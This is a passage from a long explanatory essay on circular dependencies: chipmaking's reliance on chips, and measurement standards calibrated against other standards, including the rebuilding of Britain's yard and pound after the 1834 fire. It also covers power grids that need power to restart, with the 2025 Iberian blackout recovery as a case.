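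Other companies were already designing with computers. The Computer History Museum's *Computer Aided Design Tools Developed for ICs* describes how IBM engineers were drawing circuit modules on graphical displays by 1966, while software checked the designs and converted them into mask patterns. The museum's *Designing Integrated Circuits* mentions a mainframe system for custom chips at Fairchild in 1967. Computers were useful, but a company that wanted to save money could still do most of the work without them.

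### When hand drawing stopped being practical

In January 1979, Intel's Bill Lattin reported in *VLSI Design Methodology* that a layout designer completed five to ten transistors a day, including checks and corrections, even with an interactive drawing system. He expected chips with well over 100,000 transistors by 1982, and calculated that a chip with 100,000 would take 60 person-years to lay out and another 60 to debug.

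The table scales his layout estimate proportionally. The dates and transistor counts come from *Coping with the Complexity of Microprocessor Design at Intel*, a history of Intel's design software by Gelsinger, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2016).

| Intel processor | Year | Transistors | Person-years to draw each transistor separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4004 | 1971 | 2,300 | 1.4 |
| 8086 | 1978 | 29,000 | 17 |
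| 80286 | 1982 | 134,000 | 80 |
| 80386 | 1985 | 275,000 | 165 |
| Intel486 | 1989 | 1.2 million | 720 |
| Pentium | 1993 | 3.1 million | 1,860 |

At the same rate, a chip with ten billion transistors would take six million person-years.

Designers didn't draw the later chips one transistor at a time. Lattin's remedy was to draw a small block once and copy it. The 8086's designers had drawn only about 6,600 of its 29,000 transistors. He thought more regular designs could cut the 60 person-years to 5.

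Repetition delayed the problem by a few years. For the 80286, engineers still translated a software model of the chip into circuit diagrams by hand, work that Gelsinger and colleagues call laborious. For the 80386, programs from the University of California, Berkeley, running on an IBM mainframe, laid out most of the control logic automatically. One goal for the next processor was to have no hand-drawn circuit diagrams. One Intel manager wanted a new microprocessor every two years and thought that only new tools would make that possible.

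Drawing chips by hand stopped being practical in the early 1980s, at around 100,000 transistors per chip, because it took too much time and too many people. People could have continued, but the chips would have been late, expensive and probably full of mistakes.

Gelsinger and colleagues write that chip engineers once favored the "tall, thin designer", someone who could follow a design through every level, and that today's engineers are highly specialized. By the group definition of understanding, no understanding is lost as long as the specialists can still combine their knowledge. But specialization means few of them have practiced the whole job, which would matter if they ever had to do it without the software.

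### The shortage of 2021 to 2023

This circular dependence caused trouble during the pandemic. Demand for electronics rose, chips ran short, and chipmakers ordered more machines to make more of them. The companies that build the machines then couldn't get enough chips to put in them. "They need chips to make more chips," SEMI's president, Ajit Manocha, told reporters in 2022, according to Tech Wire Asia's *Chip shortage*.

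Taiwan News, citing the newspaper Nikkei, reported that the average wait for chipmaking equipment rose from three to four months in 2019 to 10 to 12 months in 2021. In 2022 toolmakers warned customers that they might wait up to 18 months for some machines. Shilov (2022), in *TSMC and ASML*, put the wait for one of ASML's deep-ultraviolet lithography machines at about two years. He also reported that TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, was pushing some spending into 2023 because it couldn't get the equipment.

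A shortage of a few electronic components delayed $300 million of revenue at Applied Materials, a large American maker of chip-making tools, in the quarter that ended in October 2021. Its finance chief said that only 10 of the thousands of electronic components in its machines had been hard to get, according to Electronic Design's *Applied Materials Says Chip Scarcity Is Hitting Its Chip-Making Tools* (2021). The company's suppliers were short of ordinary analog, power and logic chips for the controllers that run its equipment. The delayed revenue was about 5 percent of the $6.12 billion that Applied Materials took in that quarter, which was up from $4.69 billion a year earlier.

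These figures make the circle look less alarming than the slogan about needing chips to make chips suggests. The toolmakers were still operating, and they were short of more than chips. Potoroaca's *Equipment delays are slowing chipmakers' expansion plans* also lists shortages of lenses, pumps, valves, special cables and engineering plastics. Some of the delay came from everybody ordering at once. Nobody has worked out how many of the 18 months were due to missing chips.

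### How the toolmakers got their chips

The easiest solution was to supply equipment makers first. SEMI estimated that chipmaking equipment uses "far less than 1%" of the chips sold worldwide, so chipmakers could meet that demand in full with little effect on other customers. The Quint's *Catch-22* quotes the chief executive of Microchip Technology, a maker of microcontrollers, as saying that any chip holding up an equipment maker "goes right to the top of our priority list".

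SEMI argued for this policy with what it called a multiplier effect. A machine for testing FPGAs contains about 80 of them and can test about 320,000 a year, a ratio of 4,000 to one. SEMI represents the equipment makers, so it had an interest in the conclusion, and the ratio overstates the tester's contribution. A tester doesn't make any chips, and every chip it tests has already passed through many other machines. But the basic argument is sound, because giving a few chips to toolmakers early, unlike giving them to a carmaker, leads to far more chips later.

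Redesigning a product to replace a scarce chip with one that was easier to buy was slower, because the manufacturer had to test whether the product still worked properly. According to TechSpot, some companies avoided that time and expense by salvaging the original chips from other products. ASML's chief executive said that a large industrial conglomerate was buying washing machines to get at their chips. The conglomerate was putting the chips into industrial modules, so this widely repeated story is evidence that salvage works, but not that toolmakers relied on it.

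According to Timings, ASML also offered software and hardware upgrades that let customers' existing lithography machines process more wafers per hour. It shipped some new machines early by skipping part of the testing at its own factory and finishing it at the customer's. Shilov reports that the company planned to do this with 15 of the 55 most advanced machines it expected to ship in 2022.

It is unclear when, or whether, waiting times fully returned to normal. At the end of its 2022 financial year, Applied Materials expected to need another two to four quarters to work through its backlog, according to Insider Monkey's *Applied Materials, Inc. (NASDAQ:AMAT) Q4 2022 Earnings Call Transcript*. A quarter later the backlog had grown for the ninth time in a row, though the company expected it to start shrinking during 2023, as AllMind's *AMAT Q1 2023 Earnings Call* records. In spring 2025 SEMI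 (2025) surveyed the industry and found that waits for equipment were still longer than normal, mostly 31 weeks or more. Fewer than 40 people answered the questions about waits, so the finding is rough.

By 2026 the problem was back, this time because of demand for AI. In June, *Chip test equipment makers hit by FPGA, CPU supply crunch* (Wang, 2026) reported that makers of chip-testing machines were again severely short of chips. By August, waits for some equipment had reached 12 to 24 months (*Chip Equipment Crunch Reportedly Pushes Lead Times to 24 Months*, TrendForce, 2026). In September, *Chip equipment makers face waits of up to 40 months* (Wang, 2026) reported even longer waits for critical parts.

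The shortage therefore tested this circular dependency only mildly. Chip production never came close to stopping, but toolmakers had to compete for chips, and the industry's dependence on its own products slowed its expansion.

### Starting again without any chips

A restart with no working chips would be much harder, and nobody has tried it. The history of the 4004 is the best reason to think it possible. People designed that chip with pencils, slide rules and very little computer time, and engineers had built computers from separate transistors before chips existed. If the necessary skills and materials survived, engineers could in principle follow the same route, much as Guix's volunteers built up their software from 357 bytes.

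Small-scale work gives some idea of where people might begin if they had to rebuild chipmaking. Sam Zeloof started making chips in his parents' garage in New Jersey while he was in high school. He made one with six transistors in 2018 and one with 100 in 2021, with features of about 10 micrometers, similar to those of Intel's 4004 processor. Students at the University of California, Berkeley, make and test simple chips in a one-semester course. One person or a class can therefore reach roughly the technology of 1970, though with far fewer transistors than the 4004 had.

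None of them started from nothing, however. Zeloof bought his silicon wafers, worked with second-hand laboratory equipment, and projected his patterns with a modified video projector, which forms its image with a chip. People restarting without chips would have to replace all of that. They would need very pure silicon, furnaces, chemicals and optics, and they would have to make precise tools with less precise ones. They would also need instructions on paper, because they couldn't read a disk.

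Progress from there would be slow. Intel took 22 years to get from the 4004 to the Pentium, with sales of each generation paying for the next and a whole industry working on the same problems. A second attempt could skip the dead ends if good records survived, but it would have fewer customers, since a society without chips would have more urgent things to pay for.

A leading-edge factory would be much harder to rebuild. Potoroaca writes that one of ASML's extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines has more than 100,000 components from almost 800 suppliers and costs up to $200 million. Timings adds that some of its mirrors have layers polished to an atom's thickness and take months to make, and that the finished machine fills three cargo planes. A factory needs dozens of kinds of machine, and this is only one of them. Making a chip in a garage doesn't show that anyone could rebuild all this,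 because the hard part is restoring hundreds of specialized companies that have each spent decades learning to make one thing.

Rebuilding would be easier after a disaster that destroyed factories but spared most existing chips. ASML says that 96 percent of the machines it has ever sold still work, according to Potoroaca, and it regularly refurbishes older ones. Engineers would have many machines to start from, and they could repair some of them with chips from other equipment, such as washing machines.

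### Circuits that engineers cannot explain

Rebuilding a factory wouldn't restore an understanding of everything it made, and engineers have begun to make circuits that they never understood. Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University uses AI to design chips for high-frequency wireless signals. These chips combine ordinary circuits with metal structures, such as antennas, resonators and signal splitters, whose shapes determine how they affect the signal.

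Designers usually start from known structures and adjust them until they meet the requirements. Sengupta's group instead starts from the requirements and has AI work backwards to a design (Princeton University, 2025). This takes hours instead of the weeks a person would need, according to Live Science's *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'*. The resulting shapes look random. "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," Sengupta says in The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*.

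Sengupta's group could still test the designs. A wireless component has numerical requirements, such as how much of a signal gets through at each frequency. Engineers can calculate those numbers for any shape from the laws of electromagnetism and measure them on a finished chip. The group did both, including for complete amplifiers. This is an independent check, since a bad design would have produced bad measurements whatever the AI model predicted.

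In the 1980s, Intel similarly used a program to decide where to put blocks of circuitry on the 80386. It used simulated annealing, a method that makes random changes and mostly keeps the ones that help. Gelsinger and colleagues write that the idea "seemed rather chaotic at best" but that the results were quite good. Nobody could have explained the position of every block, but nobody needed to, because another program checked that the finished chip had the right connections. The engineers still knew what each block did, whereas with the Princeton structures, people can predict what the whole shape does but can't say what each part contributes.

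The missing explanation would matter most when a circuit failed in a way that the tests hadn't covered. Faggin and colleagues describe such a failure in the 4004. Some chips occasionally failed at high temperature, then passed when Faggin retested them. After a week, he found that part of the circuit that selected memory cells was letting stored charge leak away. Another chip in the set, the 4002, used the same circuit but had never shown the problem. Because he knew the cause, Faggin wrote a test for the 4002, found that it could fail too, and changed both designs before full production began.

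## Measuring instruments calibrated by other instruments

Somebody also has to check the instruments used to find a fault like the one in the 4004. A technician who suspects that a voltmeter reads too high can calibrate it by comparing it with a more accurate one and recording the difference. The more accurate voltmeter was itself calibrated against a better one, and the chain usually ends at a national laboratory. The laboratory has no better standard to check its best one against, so the chain has a trust loop at the top.

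When one instrument is used to calibrate another, its errors pass to the second. In 1742 the clockmaker George Graham marked a yard on a brass bar for the Royal Society. Airy's *Account of the Construction of the New National Standard of Length* (1857) reprints a history by the astronomer Richard Sheepshanks, who traced every accurate English scale of the previous hundred years back to that bar. The instrument maker John Bird's scale was about 0.001 inch shorter than Graham's yard. Edward Troughton copied a scale of Bird's, so Troughton's scales were short by about the same amount. A scale by Bird and one by Troughton would therefore agree well, but only because both derived from the same scale.

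Graham's yard was also open to doubt. He marked a second yard on the same bar from a different official standard, and the two differed by 0.0075 inch. Nobody could tell which was correct, because there was nothing to check them against. In 1824 Parliament settled the matter by declaring that a brass bar Bird had made in 1760 was the yard, which made that bar correct by definition from then on.

### Making a flat plate without a flat plate

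Some properties can be measured without a reference standard at the top of the calibration chain. Machinists check whether a surface is flat by laying it against a plate they know to be flat, but they can make the first flat plate without copying another one. They need three rough metal plates, some pigment and a scraper. The engineer Joseph Whitworth promoted this method in Britain in the 1840s.

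The worker spreads a thin film of pigment on plate A, lays plate B face down on it, and slides B slightly. The pigment marks B's high spots, which the worker scrapes down. After enough rounds, A and B touch everywhere. They still might not be flat, because A could be slightly domed and B slightly hollow.

Let a, b and c be the heights of the three surfaces above a perfect plane at matching points, with negative numbers for hollows. Plates A and B touch everywhere if

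a + b = 0,

which any dome satisfies if the hollow matches it. Fitting the third plate to both of the others adds two more conditions:

b + c = 0 and a + c = 0.

The first equation gives b = −a. The second then gives c = −b = a, so the third becomes 2a = 0, and all three plates must be flat. In the workshop, if A is domed and B is hollow, any plate C that fits B is also domed, so A and C rock when the worker puts them together. The worker scrapes them a little and works through the pairs again, repeating this until every pair fits.

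The equations leave out the fact that turning a plate face down swaps its left and right sides. All three plates could have the same slight twist, with the northeast and southwest corners a thousandth of an inch high and the other two corners a thousandth low. When one plate was laid face down on another, its high corners would land on the other's low corners, so every pair would fit perfectly even though no plate was flat.

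The worker can catch this by giving the upper plate a quarter turn and testing again. High corners now meet high corners, so the plate rests on two corners and leaves gaps of about four thousandths of an inch at the other two. A quarter turn can miss more complicated ripples, so workers also try other angles and slide the plates across each other. The plates can fail any of these tests, as Glymour required of a fair test, and none of the tests uses a flat surface as a reference.

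Flatness is a special case, though, because a flat surface has zero deviation and zero is the same for everybody. No comparison of three bars with each other can show that any of them is a yard long. Airy describes a similar calculation with three bronze bars, numbered 45, 69 and 74, whose makers could measure only the combined length of two at a time. Compared with twice the length of a reference bar, the pairs differed by these amounts, in micrometer divisions of about 0.000036 inch:

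- Bars 69 and 74: +4.01
- Bars 45 and 69: +1.36
- Bars 45 and 74: −0.91

Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives twice the difference for bar 69, which was therefore 3.14 divisions longer than the reference bar. Bar 74 was 0.87 divisions longer and bar 45 was 1.78 shorter. The algebra is the same as for the plates, but all three answers would be wrong if the reference bar was wrong.

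### Thermometers without a known temperature

Temperature is harder still, because nobody can see it. The philosopher Hasok Chang uses the history of thermometers in his 2004 book *Inventing Temperature* to ask how people can establish a measurement when they have nothing reliable to start from. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture slides on the book, gives the central problem in four steps:

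1. People want to measure a quantity X, such as temperature, that they cannot observe directly.
2. They infer it from a quantity Y that they can observe, such as the height of a column of mercury.
3. To do this they need a law that gives X for every value of Y, or X = f(Y).
4. They cannot test the law without knowing both X and Y, and they have no way to know X without the law.

Early thermometer makers hardly tried to solve this problem. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workman used his own standards, "without any agreement or reference to one another" (quoted by NYU). Makers later marked their scales at fixed points, such as the temperatures of melting ice and boiling water. But checking that water always boils at the same temperature seems to require a thermometer.

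Thermometers calibrated to the same two fixed points still give different readings between those points. When a mercury thermometer reads 50°C, one filled with alcohol reads 44°C and one filled with water reads 26°C.

In 1772 the natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc tried to find a true temperature by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, which he reasoned should end up exactly halfway between the two. On his scale of 0 to 80, halfway was 40. A mercury thermometer came closest, at 38.6, while alcohol read 33.7 and water 19.2. De Luc concluded that nature had given people mercury for making thermometers. But he had assumed that water takes the same amount of heat to warm by one degree whatever its temperature, and he couldn't check this without a thermometer he trusted. Later writers rejected the assumption but disagreed about the direction of the error. John Dalton's theory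 of heat implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated, and René-Just Haüy's implied that they were cooler.

The French physicist Henri Victor Regnault, who published his results in 1847, tested thermometers without relying on a theory of heat. He required only that thermometers of the same type agree with each other, which he called comparability. If two mercury thermometers give different readings in the same bath, an observer can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing the true temperature.

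Mercury thermometers failed. Glass expands too, and different kinds of glass expand differently, so Regnault's readings depended on what the tube was made of.

All of them matched an air thermometer at 100°C. The table shows how many degrees each read above or below it at higher temperatures.

| Glass around the mercury | Air thermometer at 150°C | Air thermometer at 250°C | Air thermometer at 350°C |
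|---|---|---|---|
| Choisy-le-Roi crystal | +0.40 | +3.00 | +10.50 |
| Ordinary glass | −0.20 | +0.05 | +4.00 |
| Green glass | +0.30 | +1.85 | No reading |
| Swedish glass | +0.15 | +1.44 | No reading |

Air thermometers, which indicate temperature by the pressure of a fixed quantity of air, passed the test. Regnault filled two of them with air, one at about three-quarters of the pressure of the other, and heated both to about 340°C. Their readings never differed by more than 0.3 degrees.

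There was still some circularity in Regnault's apparatus. Part of the air sat in thin connecting tubes, and he corrected for its temperature using mercury thermometers, which he had just discredited. Chang defends this because the tubes held so little air that an error there would hardly have affected the result, and because mercury thermometers agreed well with air thermometers at low temperatures. Regnault was testing whether the final readings agreed, and they could have disagreed however he arrived at them.

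Comparability rests on one assumption, which Chang calls the principle of single value, that a real physical property can have only one value in a given situation. Chang thinks that neither logic nor experience can prove this, but that people cannot accept as real anything that violates it. Someone who moves one hand from hot water and the other from cold water into the same bowl of lukewarm water will feel two temperatures, but will conclude that their hands are unreliable, not that the water has two temperatures.

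### Agreement and truth

The obvious objection is that instruments can agree and all be wrong. Regnault showed that air thermometers agree but, as NYU points out, not that air expands evenly as it gets hotter. If it expands unevenly in the same way at every density, two thermometers filled with air at different densities will agree perfectly and both be off. In Regnault's own results, a thermometer filled with a sulfur-based gas read almost 3 degrees lower than an air thermometer at about 320°C, and comparability doesn't settle which reading is right. Several types of thermometer could each pass the test and contradict one another, or none might pass.

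Chang found the same weakness in the history of measuring very high temperatures. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank. Critics objected that clay might not shrink evenly, and preferred other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool. But Chang writes that those methods were no better established than Wedgwood's, and that "their main strength was in their agreement with each other".

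Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* explains that, in Chang's account, agreement didn't give Regnault final proof, since he could always have varied something else. At some point he had to judge that the agreement was good enough to support further work. Chang calls the larger process epistemic iteration, which The HPS Podcast summarizes as starting from an imperfect position and using the results of inquiry to correct it. People trusted their sense of hot and cold enough to accept the first crude thermometers, which mostly agreed with it, and later trusted thermometers enough to correct their senses.

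Coherentism is the view that beliefs support each other without any secure foundation. NYU's *Study Questions for Chang (2004) Inventing Temperature* asks students why Chang treats it as a philosophy of progress instead of justification. So the reply partly answers a different question. An iteration only has to leave people with a better thermometer than they had, not guarantee that it is right.

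This seems a reasonable answer to the claim that circularity makes progress impossible. It is less reassuring to someone who has to rely on a thermometer today, because iteration removes only the errors that a later test exposes. For temperature, that test became possible when William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined a scale that doesn't depend on any particular substance. Physicists could then work out how far air departs from it, and the departure was small. Regnault could not have known that when he chose air, and the thermometer he recommended worked for years before people could explain why it was nearly right. It also helped that he didn't rely on the best-known theoretical argument for air thermometers, by Pierre-Simon Laplace, which wrongly treated heat as a fluid.

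### The fire at Westminster

On October 16, 1834, fire destroyed much of the Palace of Westminster, including the House of Commons chamber, as History of Parliament's *Four prorogations and a conflagration* (2026) recounts. Britain's legal standards of length and weight were inside. The bar that defined the yard was recovered, but the fire had melted out one of the two gold pins that marked its ends. Miller, in *On the Construction of the New Imperial Standard Pound*, writes that the standard pound was never found.

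Parliament had prepared for this in the act of 1824, which made Bird's bar the legal yard and explained how to replace it. The act gave the length of a pendulum that takes one second to swing across, in London, in a vacuum and at sea level, as 39.1393 inches. Anyone could therefore recover the yard by building such a pendulum and taking 36/39.1393 of its length. The pound could be recovered from the weight of a cubic inch of distilled water, which was 252.458 grains under stated conditions, with 5,760 grains to the pound. This required knowing the length of an inch, so the yard had to be recovered first. The French had a similar plan for recovering the metre from a pendulum in Paris, according to *The Yard, Pendulum, and Metre*.

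The government appointed a commission in May 1838 to decide what to do. In December 1841 it advised against both recipes. Several of the corrections behind the pendulum figure had proved wrong or doubtful. Henry Kater, who measured the pendulum, had swung it in air and calculated how it would swing in a vacuum. The German astronomer Friedrich Bessel later found that the usual correction for air was much too small, and that Kater's should have been about 1.655 times as large. Airy, who chaired the commission, writes that the resulting error in the yard would have been visible to the naked eye.

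The pendulum was also less independent of the old standards than it looked. Kater had measured its length with a brass scale belonging to Sir George Shuckburgh, not with the legal yard. He later found that barely detectable unevenness in the table under such a scale could change the scale's apparent length by 1/600 of an inch, so the accuracy of the natural standard depended on both the scale and the table it lay on.

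The commission's objection to the water recipe was simpler. The best English, French, Austrian, Swedish and Russian values for the weight of a given volume of water differed by up to 1/1,200, while people could compare two metal weights to about one part in a million. For a troy pound, that means an uncertainty of up to 4.8 grains rather than about 0.006 grains. Decades later, *Re-determination of the mass of a cubic inch of distilled water* still argued for measuring the figure again.

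Several copies survived, bars and weights that people had compared directly with the lost standards. The commission was convinced that rebuilding the standards from these copies would be more reliable than rebuilding them from any experiment on nature.

### Rebuilding the yard

Five good length standards that had been compared with the lost yard still existed. The owner of one refused to lend it. The other four were a scale Kater had made for the Royal Society, a tubular scale belonging to the Royal Astronomical Society, and two iron bars from the Ordnance Survey, the national mapping agency. The astronomer Francis Baily began comparing them in January 1844.

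Baily soon found that the comparisons were less reliable than the commission had hoped. One Ordnance bar measured longer or shorter than the other depending on whether he had put pieces of card under its supports. The tubular scale seemed to have changed length since 1834. The thermometers were another problem, since metal expands when it warms. Two that belonged with the Ordnance bars differed by one degree Fahrenheit, and nobody knew which, if either, was correct. That difference was enough to change the apparent length of an iron yard by about 0.0002 inch.

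Baily died that August, and Sheepshanks took over. He decided that he could not measure length properly without better thermometers, and that none he could buy were good enough. So he had to calibrate his own from scratch.

The bore of a glass tube is never quite even, so equally spaced marks do not stand for equal amounts of mercury. Sheepshanks separated a thread of mercury about half as long as the scale and moved it from one half of the tube to the other. If the thread looked longer in one half, the bore was narrower there, and he could correct the midpoint without knowing how much mercury he had. Shorter threads let him correct smaller divisions. He set the two ends of the scale with melting ice and steam. Like the three plates, the method needed no better instrument of the same kind. After he boiled an old thermometer, its freezing point dropped by a quarter to a third of a degree,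 so he used thermometers he had not exposed to great heat since checking them. None was really finished before the end of 1847.

He did the comparisons in a cellar under Somerset House in London, with microscopes mounted on stone piers. The bars floated in mercury, inside a trough of water that kept their temperature even. They usually rested for at least 18 hours before anyone read them. Airy estimated that the project took nearly 200,000 microscope readings.

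In July 1848 Sheepshanks reported his first results. He had compared a new brass bar with several old scales and used each scale's recorded relation to the lost yard to work out the new bar's length.

| Route back to the lost yard | Length of the new bar (inches) |
|---|---|
| Shuckburgh's scale, from 0 to 36 inches | 36.000084 |
| Shuckburgh's scale, from 10 to 46 inches | 36.000280 |
| Kater's scale for the Royal Society | 36.000229 |
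| First Ordnance bar | 36.000303 |
| Second Ordnance bar | 36.000275 |

The average is 36.000234 inches. The routes differ by up to 0.00022 inch (about one part in 160,000), which is less than a tenth of the width of a human hair. Sheepshanks preferred 36.00025, "if in such a matter such a difference be worth notice".

He then found a better way to light the marks and discarded all of this earlier work. He measured again, using only Kater's scale and the Ordnance bars as references, and arrived at a bronze bar that he took to be 35.999992 inches of the old yard. He compared the candidates for the new national standard with this bar.

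No one noticed until late in the work that the observers disagreed. Sheepshanks and a colleague, William Simms the younger, got results for the same bar that differed by 0.0000198 inch, although the scatter in each man's own readings suggested errors of only 0.0000015 and 0.0000026 inch. Each had a slightly different habit of judging where a line was, which affected all his readings, so an independent check required a different person at the microscope. More observers took more readings, and the committee averaged the observers' results with equal weight.

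The tubular scale may have been rejected unfairly. Baily's evidence that it had changed came partly from comparing lines on different sides of the tube. While reading the proofs of his report, Airy checked Baily's original notes and found that Baily had swapped the plus and minus signs in one set of results. The change was much smaller than everyone had thought. By then the scale had been out of favor for 14 years, and the new yard was already the legal standard.

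The committee recommended a bronze bar as the new yard in March 1854, and Parliament made it legal on July 30, 1855, almost 21 years after the fire. Sheepshanks had been comparing bars until the day before his fatal stroke, and the royal assent came the day after the stroke. He and Baily had both refused pay.

Strictly speaking, nobody could say how closely the new yard matched the old one. Two large, irregular dots marked the length on Bird's old bar, and Airy thought that length had been "truly indeterminate". The new bar had fine lines instead, so people could compare it with its copies far more accurately than they ever could with the old one. They also understood the sources of error much better, including how bars bend on their supports and how observers differ.

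Parliament dropped the pendulum and ordered that any future replacement come from copies. One went to the Royal Mint, one to the Royal Society and one to the observatory at Greenwich, and builders walled up a fourth in the new Palace of Westminster. Dozens more went to other governments and institutions. In 1864 surviving members of the committee inspected the national yard through powerful microscopes and judged its condition so perfect that they didn't need to compare it with the copies, according to UK Parliament's *The standards of weight and measure*. Only the comparison they skipped could have detected shrinkage, because a bar can shrink and still look perfect.

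### Rebuilding the pound

The pound was easier to replace in one way, because people can compare weights more precisely than lengths. In 1829, before the old pound was lost, a Captain von Nehus compared it with two platinum copies, 300 times for one and 140 times for the other. William Miller, a professor of mineralogy at Cambridge, used these to make the new pound.

His main difficulty was that air buoys up a bulky object more than a compact one, so a brass pound and a much smaller platinum pound that balance in air would not balance in a vacuum. To correct for this, he needed the lost pound's density, which nobody had recorded. He estimated it from a drawing, the weight's dimensions and three similar weights that had survived.

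With that estimate, the two platinum copies gave values for the lost pound that differed by only 0.00019 grain, or about one part in 30 million. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both calculations used the same estimated density. If the estimate was off by 2 percent, both values were off by about 0.016 grain in the same direction, more than 80 times the difference between them, and comparing the copies could not have revealed the error. An error that small didn't matter for everyday trade, since shopkeepers weigh things in air and a grain is about 1/7,000 of an ordinary pound.

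### Constants instead of objects

Britain and the United States have since tied their yards and pounds to the metre and the kilogram, but the kilogram long had the same weakness as the old standards. From 1889 it was defined as the mass of a platinum-iridium cylinder in a vault near Paris. Over about a century, most of the official copies seemed to gain around 50 micrograms compared with the cylinder. The cylinder could just as easily have lost mass, but its mass was one kilogram by definition.

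On May 20, 2019, the countries that maintain the International System of Units (SI) replaced the cylinder that had defined the kilogram with a fixed value of the Planck constant, which relates the energy of light to its frequency. The kilogram now follows from that value and the definitions of the metre and the second. The countries redefined the ampere, the kelvin and the mole in a similar way. The metre already depended on the speed of light, and the second on a frequency of cesium atoms.

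One way to get from the Planck constant to an actual kilogram is a Kibble balance, named after the British physicist Bryan Kibble. A current I flows through a coil in a magnetic field and holds up a mass m against gravity g. If B is the strength of the field and L the length of the wire, then

mg = BLI.

B and L are hard to measure accurately. So the operator then moves the same coil through the same field at speed v, which produces a voltage

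V = BLv.

Dividing one equation by the other removes both B and L and leaves

m = VI/(gv).

Lasers and clocks measure v and g, and two quantum effects make it possible to express the voltage and current in terms of the Planck constant.

This repeats the approach of 1824 with a constant of nature in place of an object, but the preparation was much better. Parliament had relied on one man's pendulum and a wrong correction. Before 2019, physicists measured the Planck constant by two largely unrelated methods, using Kibble balances and counting the atoms in nearly perfect silicon spheres, and the results agreed to within a few parts in 100 million.

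The change removed the object at the top of the chain. A fire can no longer destroy the definition of the kilogram, and no one has to ask permission to compare a weight with the cylinder. Any laboratory that has a Kibble balance or a silicon sphere, and people who know how to use it, can start from the published number. Few laboratories have these, so almost everyone else still gets the kilogram through a chain of metal weights. The instruments still depend on other instruments, including lasers, clocks and voltmeters, and on the chips inside them.

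Laboratories still have to compare results to find out whether a particular balance is working properly, much as Regnault did with his thermometers, because a fixed constant doesn't show this. When they first compared their kilograms under the new definition, the results differed by more than their stated uncertainties could explain. They agreed to use a consensus value, based on an average, until the results agree better.

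## Power grids that need electricity to restart

Most power stations need electricity to restart. A plant that makes steam needs pumps to move water, fans to supply air and motors to circulate oil through the turbine, and it normally starts them with power from the grid. A nuclear plant needs electricity even after it shuts down, because its fuel stays hot. Spain's nuclear regulator, CSN (2026), explains that diesel generators start automatically when the outside supply fails. These generators can keep the plant safe, but they produce far too little power to restart it.

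A power station that needs electricity to restart can usually draw it from other stations on the grid. If the whole grid goes down, every station needs power from the others, which is an availability loop. Engineers call restarting the grid from this state a black start.

### Starting one station at a time

A black start begins with a station that can start without power from the grid. CleanTechnica's *From Darkness to Light* (2025) lists hydroelectric dams, specially equipped gas turbines and small diesel generators. Hydroelectric plants suit the job because their energy is already stored behind the dam. A battery or small diesel engine runs the controls and magnetizes the generator, operators open the gates, and falling water turns the turbine.

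From there, operators work outward:

1. They connect the generator to a dead transmission line that leads to another power station. A line that carries hardly any load tends to push its own voltage up, so the generator has to hold the voltage down.
2. The second station uses this power to start its pumps and fans, and then its own generator, which is often much larger.
3. Operators connect some customers. Generation has to match consumption from second to second, so they add customers in small blocks. Too large a block slows the generators down, and they may disconnect to protect themselves.
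4. They add more stations and more customers in turn. The result is an island, a small grid that runs by itself.
5. They join islands together, after matching their voltages and getting their alternating currents into step.

Each step makes the next one possible, as the air-cooled data center did in the example of the city without water. In that example, everything added to the list stayed on it, but an island can collapse at any point, and operators then have to begin again.

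A neighboring grid that is still running can also supply the initial power. Operators energize a line across the border and continue from step 2.

### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 p.m. on April 28, 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost power. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026) summarizes the 472-page final report by a panel of European experts. The table combines an early chronology from ENTSO-E (2025), the association of European grid operators, with a more detailed one in the Spanish government's *Informe no confidencial Comité de análisis 28A*. All times are Central European.

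| Time | Step in the restoration |
|---|---|
| 12:44 | A line from France brings power to the Basque Country |
| 13:04 | A line from Morocco brings power to southern Spain |
| 13:07 | The first Spanish customers, around Irún, get 31 megawatts |
| 13:35 | A second line from France reaches Catalonia |
| 14:46 | All Spanish nuclear plants have outside power for their own equipment |
| 15:14 | The first thermal power station in Spain reconnects |
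| 16:11 and 17:26 | Portugal's two black-start plants succeed after failed attempts |
| 17:49 to 19:53 | Spanish operators join the main islands |
| 18:36 | A line from Spain brings power to Portugal |
| 00:22 | Portugal's transmission grid is complete |
| About 04:00 | Spain's transmission grid is complete |

Restoring the transmission grid, which carries electricity over long distances at high voltage, took just under 12 hours in Portugal and about 15 and a half in Spain. Customers waited longer in some places. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), reported that 99.95 percent of demand had been restored by 7 a.m.

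Spain's restoration plans, which covered seven zones, relied heavily on the country's own hydroelectric plants. The European panel found that attempts to start from local plants failed in Galicia, eastern Asturias, Cantabria, Levante, Toledo and Andalusia, so those regions had to wait for power from neighboring ones. The Spanish government's June 2025 report listed hydroelectric islands in Galicia and Asturias-Cantabria among those that operators later joined to the rest, so the two reports may describe different attempts. But the government also acknowledged that several plants legally required to start without outside power could not do so stably, and joined only once outside power reached them.

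Operators started Spain's three main islands, or separately powered sections of the grid, with electricity from abroad, two from France and one from Morocco. The Moroccan link supplied 100 megawatts at first, then dropped out, and operators had to restart the southern island. Spain's links to the rest of Europe amount to only about 3 percent of its generating capacity, but a small supply can be enough to begin a restart.

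Portugal borders only Spain, which had also lost power, so it had to begin with the two plants it had under contract, the Castelo de Bode dam and the Tapada do Outeiro gas plant. Spain had power from abroad after 11 minutes, while the first Portuguese plant took 3 hours and 38 minutes to start successfully. Operators then added customers in steps of about 5 megawatts, according to INESC TEC's *The Iberian Peninsula Power Grid Blackout*. Each step was enough for a few thousand homes. Portugal had two working islands before any help arrived.

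Some of the equipment for repairing the grid had also lost power. Distribution companies couldn't operate some substations remotely, even after electricity had returned to them, and had to send people. Voice communications failed at distribution and generating companies but kept working at the national grid operators. Operators also couldn't monitor or control many small solar installations, whose output could destabilize a fragile power island.

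### Running again before anyone could explain the failure

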